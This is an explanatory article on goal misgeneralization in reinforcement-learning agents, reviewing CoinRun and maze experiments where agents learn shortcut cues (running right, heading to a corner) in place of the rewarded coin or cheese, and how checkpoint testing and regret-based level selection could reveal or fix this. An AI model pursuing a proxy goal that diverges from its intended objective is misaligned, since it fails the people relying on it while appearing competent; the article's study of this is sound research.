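# Early learning of shortcut cues in reinforcement-learning agents and what it implies about how goals form

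## What it takes to show that a cue was learned before the objective

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes over many attempts so that it collects more reward. Researchers often use simple video games as the environment, and in several of these games agents have learned unintended habits. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ran past it to the end.

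The coin is the intended objective here, and getting it produces the reward. The right-hand end is a cue because it accompanies the reward in training but does not cause it. Cue-following means going where the cue points even when the rewarded object is elsewhere.

Most published experiments tested agents only after training had stopped, so they cannot show what an agent learned first. They therefore cannot confirm or rule out the natural explanation, that such an agent learned the easy cue first and would have moved on to the coin with more training.

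### How reward changes a policy

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a neural network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. At each step, the network receives the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and outputs the probabilities of moving up, down, left and right. This rule for choosing actions is called the policy. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one play of the game). Every other step gives a reward of 0.

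A reward counts for less the later it comes. Each step of delay multiplies it by the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so cheese reached at step T is worth γ to the power T − 1. With γ = 0.98, cheese is worth 0.83 at step 10 and 0.68 at step 20. An episode's return is the sum of its discounted rewards, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. A policy's regret is how far its expected return falls below that of the best possible policy.

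Elliott and colleagues used REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's weights directly in the direction of higher return. The current policy plays a batch of episodes. For every action in the batch, the method works out how much discounted reward followed, and shifts the weights so that this action becomes more probable in that situation, in proportion to the reward. Each action contributes

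(return from this step on) × ∇ log π(action | observation),

where π is the policy and ∇ picks out the change in the weights that raises the log-probability fastest. An episode in which the mouse never finds the cheese contributes nothing.

That formula doesn't take into account why the agent was rewarded. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly every level, most of the moves that earn credit are up or left, and a network can earn that credit whether or not it uses the cheese's position. This gives some reason to suspect that the network learns the cue first, but it doesn't show that it does, because a network that tracks the cheese earns the same credit.

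Most of the game experiments used a different method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). REINFORCE discards each batch after one update, while PPO makes several passes over it. Repeated passes can change the policy far too much, so PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one and stops giving credit for further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the band and −0.39 without it.

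PPO usually also trains a critic, a function that predicts the return from each situation. The policy is then called the actor, and it learns from the difference between how an action turned out and what the critic predicted. An actor-critic agent can therefore learn to use a cue in choosing actions, in predicting return, or in both.

### Levels, and what variety does not fix

An agent that repeatedly plays the same few levels can memorize them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games designed to prevent this. An algorithm generates each level with its own layout and placement of objects, so experimenters can test an agent on levels it has never seen. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap in performance between familiar and new levels took as many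 as 10,000 training levels. In one experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed sequence and became competent at the first several. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general, so their rising training scores were not evidence of general skill.

Procedural generation keeps an agent from relying on memorized levels, but it doesn't separate the objective from a feature that the generator holds constant. If the cheese is in the same corner of every level, an agent can't learn even from ten thousand levels whether the objective is to reach the cheese or the corner.

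### Goal misgeneralization

Agents fail in unfamiliar levels in two ways. Some stop doing anything sensible, which is a failure of capability. Others still act competently but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only for this second kind of failure, in which the agent collects little reward in the new setting because it appears to optimize a different reward.

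The definition makes "appears to optimize" exact by comparing two explanations of the agent's path through a level. In the first, the path comes from something that pursues one of a list of possible reward functions. In the second, it comes from a device, meaning a fixed rule that need not maximize anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in the new setting and the first explanation makes its paths more probable, on average, than the second does. In a small gridworld, the estimated probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the spot where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started from a different square.

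*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Its example shows one agent failing both without and with that capability. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When its view was turned upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When its view was intact but its partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the partner smoothly around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another.

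*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never specify what counts as low reward, which leaves a gap in the formal definition.

### Distinguishing levels and α

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses an explicit margin instead. It represents the cue as a proxy goal, a reward function that would produce the cue-following behaviour if an agent maximized it. For the mouse, this could be +1 for first reaching the top-left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true reward, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible.

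A mouse heading for the corner may happen to run over the cheese, so an agent that follows the cue can score by accident even on a level that separates the cue from the objective.

The share of training levels that come from the distinguishing generator is α. This is slightly higher than the share of levels that separate the cue from the objective, because the generator sometimes walls off the cheese or places it in the corner by chance.

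With these definitions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can end in a cue-follower. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so on average it falls at most α short of the best policy. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α is no larger than ε, a perfect cue-follower is good enough for training to stop there. Whether training finds such a policy, and at what stage, depends on the network and the learning method, which the theorem does not cover.

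### Four histories, and what the finished agent reveals

Suppose, then, that someone trains an agent with a small α. It may follow the cue for a while and later come to pursue the objective. It may follow the cue from the moment it does anything useful and never stop. It may pursue the objective all along, with no stage of cue-following. Or both may grow together, so that the agent fetches the cheese in some distinguishing levels, runs to the corner in others, and gets better at each. (The reverse of the first history, with the objective lost and the cue taking over, is conceivable too, and the test described below would reveal it.)

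If the finished agent runs to the corner in distinguishing levels, its behaviour fits "cue only, throughout", but it fits "cue first" equally well if training stopped before the change. Elliott and colleagues describe a run in which the agent ended up going straight to the cheese, but would have headed for the top left if they had stopped training at checkpoint 2,000 (a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment in training). More tests of the finished agent's behaviour will not distinguish the two histories, because both can produce the same policy by that point and differ only in what further training would do.

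A fully trained agent that fetches the cheese doesn't show which was learned first either, because it may or may not have followed the cue earlier in training.

### Why the training curve does not settle it

The training curve plots the average return on training levels over time. It covers the whole history, but it averages over all levels, and the levels that matter are rare.

Let α be 0.05, and take a cue-follower that scores 1.0 on ordinary levels and 0.2 on distinguishing ones. Its average is

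0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96.

An agent that follows the cue averages 0.96, and one that pursues the objective perfectly averages 1.0, so switching from the cue to the objective raises the average by only 0.04. An agent that always goes for the cheese but fails 4 percent of its levels also averages 0.96, and its average also rises to 1.0 as its navigation improves. A late rise from 0.96 to 1.0 could therefore mean either that the agent dropped the cue or that it got better at navigating.

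Real curves are harder to read than this. Discounting lowers the score for reaching distant cheese. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, walls cut the cheese off in about 18 percent of the ordinary levels, so even a perfect agent averages well below 1, and finding out how far below requires solving the levels separately. There is also sampling noise, since they ran only 256 games in parallel. At α = 0.05, 256 fresh levels include about 13 from the distinguishing generator, and at α = 0.001 it takes roughly four such batches to produce one. At α = 0, the curve contains no information about the cue.

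### Scoring every checkpoint

A better test is to set aside a batch of distinguishing levels, never train on them, and score every checkpoint on them for both the true reward and the proxy goal. This combines two methods used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who scored their finished agents in both ways and, in a separate experiment, measured the true return every 100 million steps.

The second score is necessary because an agent with a low true reward may be running to the corner instead of the cheese, or it may be lost. The agent earns proxy reward only if it runs to the corner.

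The invented numbers below show what each history would look like. They assume α = 0.05, levels that end when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the corner, and the same progress on ordinary levels in all four cases (0.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0). If the cue comes first and the objective later, the two scores trade places:

| Cue first, objective later | Untrained | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
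| True reward, distinguishing levels | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Proxy reward, distinguishing levels | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Training average | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

If the agent only ever follows the cue, they do not:

| Cue only | Untrained | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, distinguishing levels | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Proxy reward, distinguishing levels | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
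| Training average | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Up to the middle checkpoint these two tables are identical, which is the earlier point about finished agents in numbers. An agent that goes for the cheese from the start never earns much proxy reward:

| Objective only | Untrained | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, distinguishing levels | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Proxy reward, distinguishing levels | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
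| Training average | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

And if both grow together, both scores rise:

| Both together | Untrained | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, distinguishing levels | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proxy reward, distinguishing levels | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training average | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At no checkpoint do the four training averages differ by more than 0.04, although the scores above them could hardly be less alike.

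The test can still mislead. The easiest mistake is to average over training runs. If half the runs end in pure cue-followers and half in pure cheese-seekers, the means are 0.6 and 0.4, which look like the scores of a single agent that does a bit of both, so each run needs its own table. Checkpoints also need to be close together. If a stage of cue-following begins and ends between two of them, the experimenter will miss it and wrongly conclude "objective only". The experimenter also has to guess the proxy goal in advance, because an agent that follows a cue nobody thought of will score low on both measures and look incompetent.

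Shah and colleagues studied a related case, a tree-chopping game with no cue. The agent gets a reward for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to stop chopping when few are left. At several points in training, they measured how strongly the agent headed for trees depending on how many remained. At its first peak in reward, the agent still chopped when only one to three trees were left, and it soon cleared most of its environments of trees. Much later in training, it waited until about seven trees were standing before it chopped. The agent clearly learned to chop indiscriminately before it learned to hold back. But its own chopping had changed the situations it was learning from, which can't happen when a fixed generator supplies the levels, so this result is weak evidence about the order in which agents learn about cheese and corners.

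All such scores show when a pattern appeared in the agent's behaviour across the levels tested. A goal in the fuller sense would be something inside the network that represents an outcome and selects actions because they lead to it. Shah and colleagues require only that behaviour be consistent with a goal, which doesn't require such a representation, and "proxy goal" has the same weaker meaning. A network can earn full proxy reward at every checkpoint without containing a representation of the corner.

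## CoinRun: agents that run right instead of fetching the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in the style of Sonic, but much simpler. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents handle levels they didn't see in training. A character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with enemies, buzzsaws and other obstacles in between. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

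The coin was therefore already at the right-hand end in the original game, and it wasn't put there to trick agents. Langosco and colleagues could train on ordinary CoinRun levels and had to change only the test.

The agent trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for each coin. At each step, its network received only the current picture of the game and had no memory of earlier ones. The picture scrolls with the character and shows only part of the level, so the coin is off-screen for most of the run. A network without memory can't steer toward a coin that isn't in the picture, so even a perfect coin-fetcher would have to run right until one appeared. The way to tell whether an agent is following a shortcut cue is therefore to check whether it goes for the coin once the coin is in view, since running right is not by itself a sign of cue-following.

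For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable spot, and agents from several training runs generally ignored it. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, so the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. For their 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the training and recorded their agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

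### How many moved coins it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents, varying the share of training, α, in which the coin lay at a random spot. At α = 0, the agents mostly ran past moved coins. At α = 0.02 they did so much less often, and at larger values less often still.

The agent played 256 games in parallel, so with only 2 percent of levels randomized, about five games on average had a randomly placed coin. The agent also had little incentive to change, because an agent that runs right hits many coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues' fixed-coin agent collected the coin in 59 percent of moved-coin levels. If a similar agent loses 41 percent of the reward on 2 percent of its levels, its average reward is less than 1 percent below the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument implies that training that stops within 1 percent of the optimum could have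 left such an agent unchanged.

One possible reason it didn't is that failed runs last longer. An agent that misses the coin and reaches the wall stays there until the 1,000 steps run out. Suppose a successful run takes about 50 steps and every miss lasts the full 1,000. At α = 0.02, misses would then make up less than 1 percent of the levels but about 14 percent of the steps the agent learns from. Some misses are deaths, which end a level early, so the true share would be lower. It could still give the agent plenty of experience of standing at the wall without getting a reward.

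Shah and colleagues at DeepMind replicated the fixed-coin result with a different algorithm and a network that had memory, using about 100 million training levels and ten training runs. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of PPO or of a memoryless network. In their videos, the agent dodges the monsters, reaches the end and stays there until time runs out.

Shah and colleagues then varied how far from the end the coin could lie. When it could be anywhere in the last 20 percent of a training level, the trained agent fetched coins from anywhere in a test level, including the first 80 percent, where it had never encountered one in training. Langosco and colleagues had also succeeded by moving the coin much farther in only a few levels. Both changes made it possible for the agent to run past a coin during training and get no reward, which is much harder to do when the coin always lies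 against the end wall.

Each agent in the series is the end product of its own training run, so the series doesn't show what any one of them did earlier in training. The agent trained at α = 0, for example, is not an early stage of the one trained at α = 0.02.

### A slightly better score than blindness would give

An agent can collect the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would collect it. The agent trained only on fixed coins missed the coin slightly less often than such a policy would.

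The excess could mean that the coin slightly influenced where the agent went, or it could come from the choice of baseline. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar excess when they compared their agent with a script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. The script got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels and the trained agent in 59.13 percent. With 50,000 test levels, chance can hardly account for the gap. But the script also ran into monsters and lava, and it got stuck. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it survived longer, and when they watched it play, it didn't seek out the coin.

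That explanation fits their gap better than it fits the earlier one. Langosco and colleagues meant their baseline to remove only the sight of the coin, so a difference in survival skills shouldn't matter.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind ran the cleanest comparison, testing the same fixed-coin agents with the coin visible and with it invisible. The rewards were nearly identical, so those agents had little or no tendency to move towards the coin. The excess that Langosco and colleagues found may be noise, or their agents may have had a slight tendency that the DeepMind agents lacked. In training, once the coin came into view, the right next few moves were those that landed the character on it, and some of that habit could have carried over to coins in new places.

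If the agent really was drawn to the coin, it had learned a little about the objective alongside the cue. The two would then have developed together, but the cue much more strongly.

### The actor ran right, and the critic favoured the wall

The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted the return. Both were small networks on top of one shared image-processing network. Langosco and colleagues tested the actor and critic separately and found that they had learned different cues.

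Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged its predictions. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels affected the prediction most, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps are weaker evidence than the averages, and the researchers acknowledged that the coin might still have had some influence.

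The researchers tested the actor on levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or turned back after overshooting. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, so the true rate of stopping is very probably below 3 percent. In a typical episode, the critic's predicted return peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin lay in training, but the actor kept running past that point.

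The actor's behaviour fits a proxy goal of moving right, while the critic's predictions fit a proxy goal of being at the wall. "Get to the end of the level" is therefore too loose a description of what this agent learned.

Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases, meaning tendencies to settle on one solution when several fit the training data equally well. Such biases could come from the difference between the two jobs. The critic has to output a number that rises as the coin gets closer, so it needs a cue that changes with distance. The end wall can serve as that cue because it is large and comes into view only near the end of the level, whereas the direction "right" is the same at every point.

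The actor has an easier job because it only has to choose a move, and moving right is a good choice almost everywhere. It never had to learn where to stop, because touching the coin ended the level and no training image showed what lay beyond the wall. The critic couldn't correct the actor during the test because it influences the actor only during training.

Later measurements on Procgen games support the idea that the actor and critic benefit from different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared PPO agents whose actor and critic shared an image-processing network with agents that had a separate network for each. One measure was how easily the agent's action could be identified from the features immediately before and after it. Compared with the shared network, the score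 was 23 percent higher in the separate actor and 48 percent lower in the separate critic. Another measure was how easily consecutive moments could be distinguished from unrelated ones using their features. This score was 96 percent lower in the separate actor and 324 percent higher in the separate critic.

Garcin and colleagues also illustrate how little information an actor may need with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an imaginary assembly line. The most compressed features that still allow perfect decisions have only two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". A CoinRun actor's features could likewise omit the coin if the right move is the same with or without it.

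This evidence is indirect because the CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared an image-processing network, so they can't have specialized there in the way Garcin and colleagues describe. They could only have used different parts of the same features. Specialization was also incomplete in the separate networks, since both the actor and the critic held more information about future reward than the shared network did.

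The split complicates the question of order, because a single agent can learn one cue for choosing moves and another for predicting reward. These tests don't show which it learned first.

### Does the network represent the coin?

When an agent runs past a coin, its network may or may not have detected the coin. Before anyone published the moved-coin result, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun for about 2 billion steps in *Understanding RL Vision*. They found a feature that responded strongly to coins in the third of the network's five convolutional layers (the layers that process the image).

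Hilton and colleagues used a version of the game that displayed the character's speed in the corner of the picture. The feature that detected coins also responded when this display showed the character moving right at full speed. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the critic's prediction jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had misidentified the shape as a coin.

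They also explained why it is hard to tell how much the coin itself mattered. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's prediction should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total on training levels, so a coin can seem to raise the prediction there even if the critic responds quite differently to a coin on its own.

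A feature also needn't affect what the agent does. The buzzsaw feature did, because when Hilton and colleagues edited the network to remove it, the share of levels in which a buzzsaw killed the character rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent. They reported no such edit for the coin feature. Their published network runs past the coin in moved-coin levels, although those levels come from a slightly different version of the game from the one it learned on. A network can evidently have a feature that responds to coins without the agent fetching them.

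Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, went further and suggested that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. The agent had been trained on levels where the coin was always in the same place, and was then tested on levels where the coin had been moved. To fix its behaviour, they allowed it at any step to let a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, choose its move.

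In the simplest version, the agent requested help whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. It did so mostly at the right-hand wall and rarely when it came across the coin. The coin's new position apparently did little to disturb its choices until it reached the end of the level. Requesting help at random moments worked better. Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector based on the agent's internal features, but found no link between its requests for help and the appearance of the coin.

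The most informative part of the study trained controllers on the moved-coin levels to decide when to call the helper. A controller that received the raw picture called for help in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another, which received only the fixed-coin agent's internal features, called in 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. This second controller called the helper near ledges, where many of the coins happened to lie, rather than in response to the coin itself.

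This is good evidence that information about the coin was at least hard to extract from those features, but it doesn't prove that there was none. The controller without the raw picture performed very well by watching for ledges, so it may have had little to gain from a faint trace of the coin. Trinh and colleagues also took the features from the agent's penultimate layer, just before the network chooses a move. By that point the network may have discarded information that doesn't affect its choice.

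An early layer could respond to the coin's shape and colour while the last layers drop this information because it never changed which move was best, which would reconcile the two studies. But the studies used different networks, so this remains a guess. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to read the coin's position from each layer of one network, using levels in which the coin and the wall are far apart.

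### Fetching the coin without new rewards

Armstrong and colleagues tried to get an agent to fetch the coin by giving it pictures of levels where the coin is not at the end, without telling it what earned a reward in those levels. Their method, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), is proprietary, which limits how far others can check it.

After training on levels with fixed coins, the agent explored 50 moved-coin levels and saved images from its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from the original training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could choose the correct hypothesis by looking at a typical image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward in place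 of the real one.

The ACE agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. It went back for the coin where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two hypotheses instead of having a human choose between them, scored 65.42 percent.

The main qualification to the claim that the agent got no new reward information is that a person told it which of the two hypotheses was right. The environment itself supplied no new reward information. The prudent version avoids this objection but achieves only about half the improvement. Even the higher-scoring version is far from fetching the coin reliably.

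The experiment does show that the original rewarded pictures contained enough information to form the coin hypothesis, once other pictures had separated the coin from the wall. The standard agent's habit was only one way to fit its training data. The ACE agent trained with a fixed coin first and learned to fetch the coin later. But the experimenters imposed that order by changing both the levels and the reward, so it doesn't show what an agent would do if it trained on one mixture of levels throughout.

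### Looking for checkpoints

All of these tests used agents that had finished their original training. Langosco and colleagues plotted the fixed-coin agent's return over time, but at α = 0 a training curve can't show whether the agent is following a cue. Shah and colleagues measured reward periodically over as many as 500,000 training updates to choose the best-scoring version of each network. They tested only that version on moved coins.

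The more recent *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) is the closest thing to a checkpoint-by-checkpoint study of CoinRun. Pandev trained five kinds of agent for 1 million steps each and mapped which parts of the picture influenced their networks at the start and after 100,000, 500,000, 800,000 and 995,000 steps. The maps gradually concentrated on platform edges and collectible objects in an agent given extra reward for encountering things it predicted badly. A standard agent that learns the value of each action had diffuse maps throughout.

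A map that lights up around the coin late in training doesn't establish that the agent learned about the coin late. Pandev didn't move the coin, so a bright patch at the end of a level could reflect the coin, the wall or both together. The agents also trained on only ten levels, few enough to memorize, and the maps were compared by eye.

No published study appears to have tested successive CoinRun checkpoints on levels where the coin has been moved. The fixed-coin experiments show that agents learned a cue in place of the objective. The claim that they learned the cue earlier than the objective is an inference, and an odd one for these agents because they never learned the objective. The comparison only makes sense for a run in which the agent eventually learns to fetch the coin.

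There is reason to expect the agent to learn the cue first in such a run. Langosco and colleagues suggest that proxy goals tend to be easier to learn, because they may depend on simpler features or, in some games, because they bring reward more often. In CoinRun, the agent also makes most of the moves that lead to a reward before the coin is in view, so early training should strengthen running right.

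However, an agent that will go for any coin it sees must also learn to run right, since otherwise it would rarely see one. An early checkpoint that runs right could therefore belong to either kind of agent. Telling them apart would require testing checkpoints from a training run with some moved coins, such as the one at α = 0.02, on levels where the coin comes into view away from the easiest path.

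## Mazes with the cheese usually in one corner

In CoinRun the coin is off-screen for most of the level, so even an agent whose only goal is the coin has to run right to find it. In a maze that fits on one screen, the agent can see the cheese from its first step, so it can't be searching for the cheese when it goes to an empty corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit the idea behind the corner mazes to Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher who proposed a similar experiment in 2019. Hubinger imagined an agent that learns to reach the end of small mazes, always marked by a green arrow, and then enters a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. Blundering about would show that the agent had failed to learn to navigate, while walking efficiently to the arrow would show that it had learned to navigate but had also learned the wrong goal.

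In that version, the place was the intended objective and the visible object was the cue. Later experiments made the cheese the objective and the corner the cue. The swap makes no difference to an agent that always finds the two together. Hubinger guessed that such an agent would favour whatever was simpler to specify from the input or easier to pursue.

### Widening the corner

Langosco and colleagues based the cheese version on Procgen's maze game, whose mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. They trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on mazes with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese at random spots, the agent went to the corner instead.

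They also trained agents on mazes where the corner was a less reliable guide to the cheese. The cheese lay at a random spot within a square region at the upper right, with sides ranging from 1 to 16 squares. Going to the corner is enough at size 1, but at size 5 the cheese could be on any open square in a region of 25, so the agent has to respond to the cheese itself at some point to finish the level.

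When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, agents did better if they had been trained with it placed within a larger region. But they still relied on location unless that region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

The discount factor of 0.999 may be part of the reason, because a detour of 40 steps reduced the reward by only about 4 percent. An agent that headed for the upper right by habit and looked for the cheese once it got there could earn almost as much reward as one that planned its route to the cheese from the start. Training on a wider corner therefore requires some response to cheese, but only weakly favours a response to cheese far away.

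### How often the cheese has to be elsewhere

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how often exceptions occurred instead of the size of the region. Their mazes have 13 by 13 squares, each with a 25 percent chance of being a wall. The ordinary generator puts the cheese in the top-left corner, and the distinguishing generator puts it on any open square. Both start the mouse on a random open square. A level ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps, so reaching the corner doesn't end it unless the cheese is there.

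The network receives three grids, one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. It therefore doesn't have to learn what cheese looks like, so a failure to fetch the cheese can't come from difficulty recognizing it.

They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps at values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, and at 0 and 1 for comparison, with eight runs per setting. They call this ordinary method domain randomization because each round of training draws fresh levels from a fixed mixture. The agents did poorly on distinguishing levels until α reached about 0.1, meaning that about one maze in ten had to come from the distinguishing generator before the agents reliably went for the cheese.

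The agents that failed had seen many exceptions. Each training round had 256 games of 128 steps, so 200 million steps took about 6,100 rounds. If each game used one maze per round, an agent saw about 1.56 million mazes. At α = 0.01, about 15,600 of these came from the distinguishing generator, but the trained mouse still went to the corner.

In CoinRun, 2 percent was enough to make a large difference. Some of the gap may come from how training time is divided among levels. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin can stand at the wall for hundreds of steps, so failed levels take up far more than their share of its experience. In the mazes, if each game keeps the same maze for the whole round, every maze contributes 128 steps whether the mouse succeeds or fails, so 2 percent of levels makes up 2 percent of the experience. But the two games differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this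 explanation.

### Lost, or heading for the corner?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two checks to find out what the low-scoring agents were doing.

They first measured the return on ordinary levels, and it was high at every value of α, so all the agents could navigate. But a mouse that navigated well on ordinary levels might be unable to do so when the cheese was somewhere unfamiliar, so they also scored the agents on distinguishing levels with the proxy goal, which they never used as a reward in training. The proxy score was high where the true score was low, and it fell as the true score rose. The failing agents could still navigate mazes with the cheese in unfamiliar places, but they went to the corner instead of the cheese.

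These scores are averages over eight runs, which can hide differences between them. To see what individual agents did, the researchers tested the agent from the first run at each setting on 122 versions of one maze, moving only the cheese and keeping the walls and starting square the same. They coloured each square of the maze according to how well the agent did when the cheese was there.

Many maps mixed successes and failures away from the route to the corner. If agents learned "go to the cheese" as a single rule, each map should be nearly all success or nearly all failure there. As α rose, the agents succeeded with the cheese in a larger share of positions. Some maps had blind spots, squares where the agent failed although it succeeded with the cheese elsewhere. A single trained agent can therefore pursue the objective in some places and not in others.

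However, only the squares off the mouse's path to the corner are informative, since even a mouse that only heads for the corner picks up cheese on its way. The maps also cover only one maze layout and one run per setting, so they show that partial learning happens but not how common it is.

As in the CoinRun series, each map shows a different agent at the end of its own training, so the spread of success outward from the corner as α increases does not represent stages of learning.

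### Why nearly perfect training can leave the cue in place

According to the theorem behind these experiments, ordinary training can end in a perfect cue-follower when α is no larger than ε, the shortfall that training tolerates. It also implies that if a share β of the test levels separates the two goals by a margin of at least C, the cue-follower falls more than β × C short of the best possible true return. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, for example, it loses more than 0.45.

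An invented case shows how small the loss is in training. Let a perfect agent average 0.80 on ordinary levels and 0.90 on distinguishing ones. (The second figure is higher because walls cut off cheese in the corner more often than cheese elsewhere, in about 18 percent of mazes compared with 7 percent.) A cue-follower also averages 0.80 on ordinary levels, but only 0.30 on distinguishing ones, where it gets cheese by accident. At α = 0.01 the two training averages are

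perfect agent: 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.801

cue-follower: 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.795

The cue-follower falls 0.006 short, so training can stop there if a shortfall of 0.01 is acceptable. The same agent falls 0.60 short in a test with only distinguishing levels.

At α = 0.1 the training averages are 0.81 and 0.75. The 0.06 shortfall is well outside the tolerance, so this cue-follower no longer counts as a solution.

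The theorem can't predict the observed threshold of about 10 percent, because nobody knows the right ε for a real training run. A network with a strong tendency to track the cheese could learn to do so at α = 0.001, and one with a strong tendency to use fixed locations could need far more exceptions than the argument requires. The theorem does explain why a high training score offers little protection against an agent that follows the cue: the reward for giving up the cue shrinks in proportion to α, however badly the agent does on the exceptions.

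### Choosing mazes by regret

One remedy is to let a second program, the adversary, choose the mazes instead of drawing them from a fixed mixture. The adversary chooses mazes where the agent has high regret, meaning that it does much worse than it could. The aim, called minimax expected regret, is a policy whose expected regret is as small as possible on the worst mixture of mazes the adversary could choose.

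A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when the cheese is elsewhere but within reach. An adversary looking for regret will therefore pick distinguishing levels as long as the mouse ignores the cheese. In the invented case above, it could choose distinguishing levels every time and expose the full shortfall of 0.60, whatever the value of α.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a regret bound for this aim. The network sees the whole maze, so in principle one policy can act optimally in every maze and have zero regret on any mixture. A policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret therefore has regret of at most ε on any mixture, including the test mixture. The bound is looser when the agent sees only part of the environment, as in CoinRun, because there may be no single policy that acts optimally in every level.

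Choosing mazes by regret works better here than choosing those with the lowest scores. The lowest score is zero, and the easiest way to get it is to wall off the cheese. When the researchers tried an adversary that minimized the return, such unsolvable mazes made up around 80 percent of its collection for most values of α. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from. Regret avoids this problem because even the best possible policy scores zero in an unsolvable maze, so the regret there is zero.

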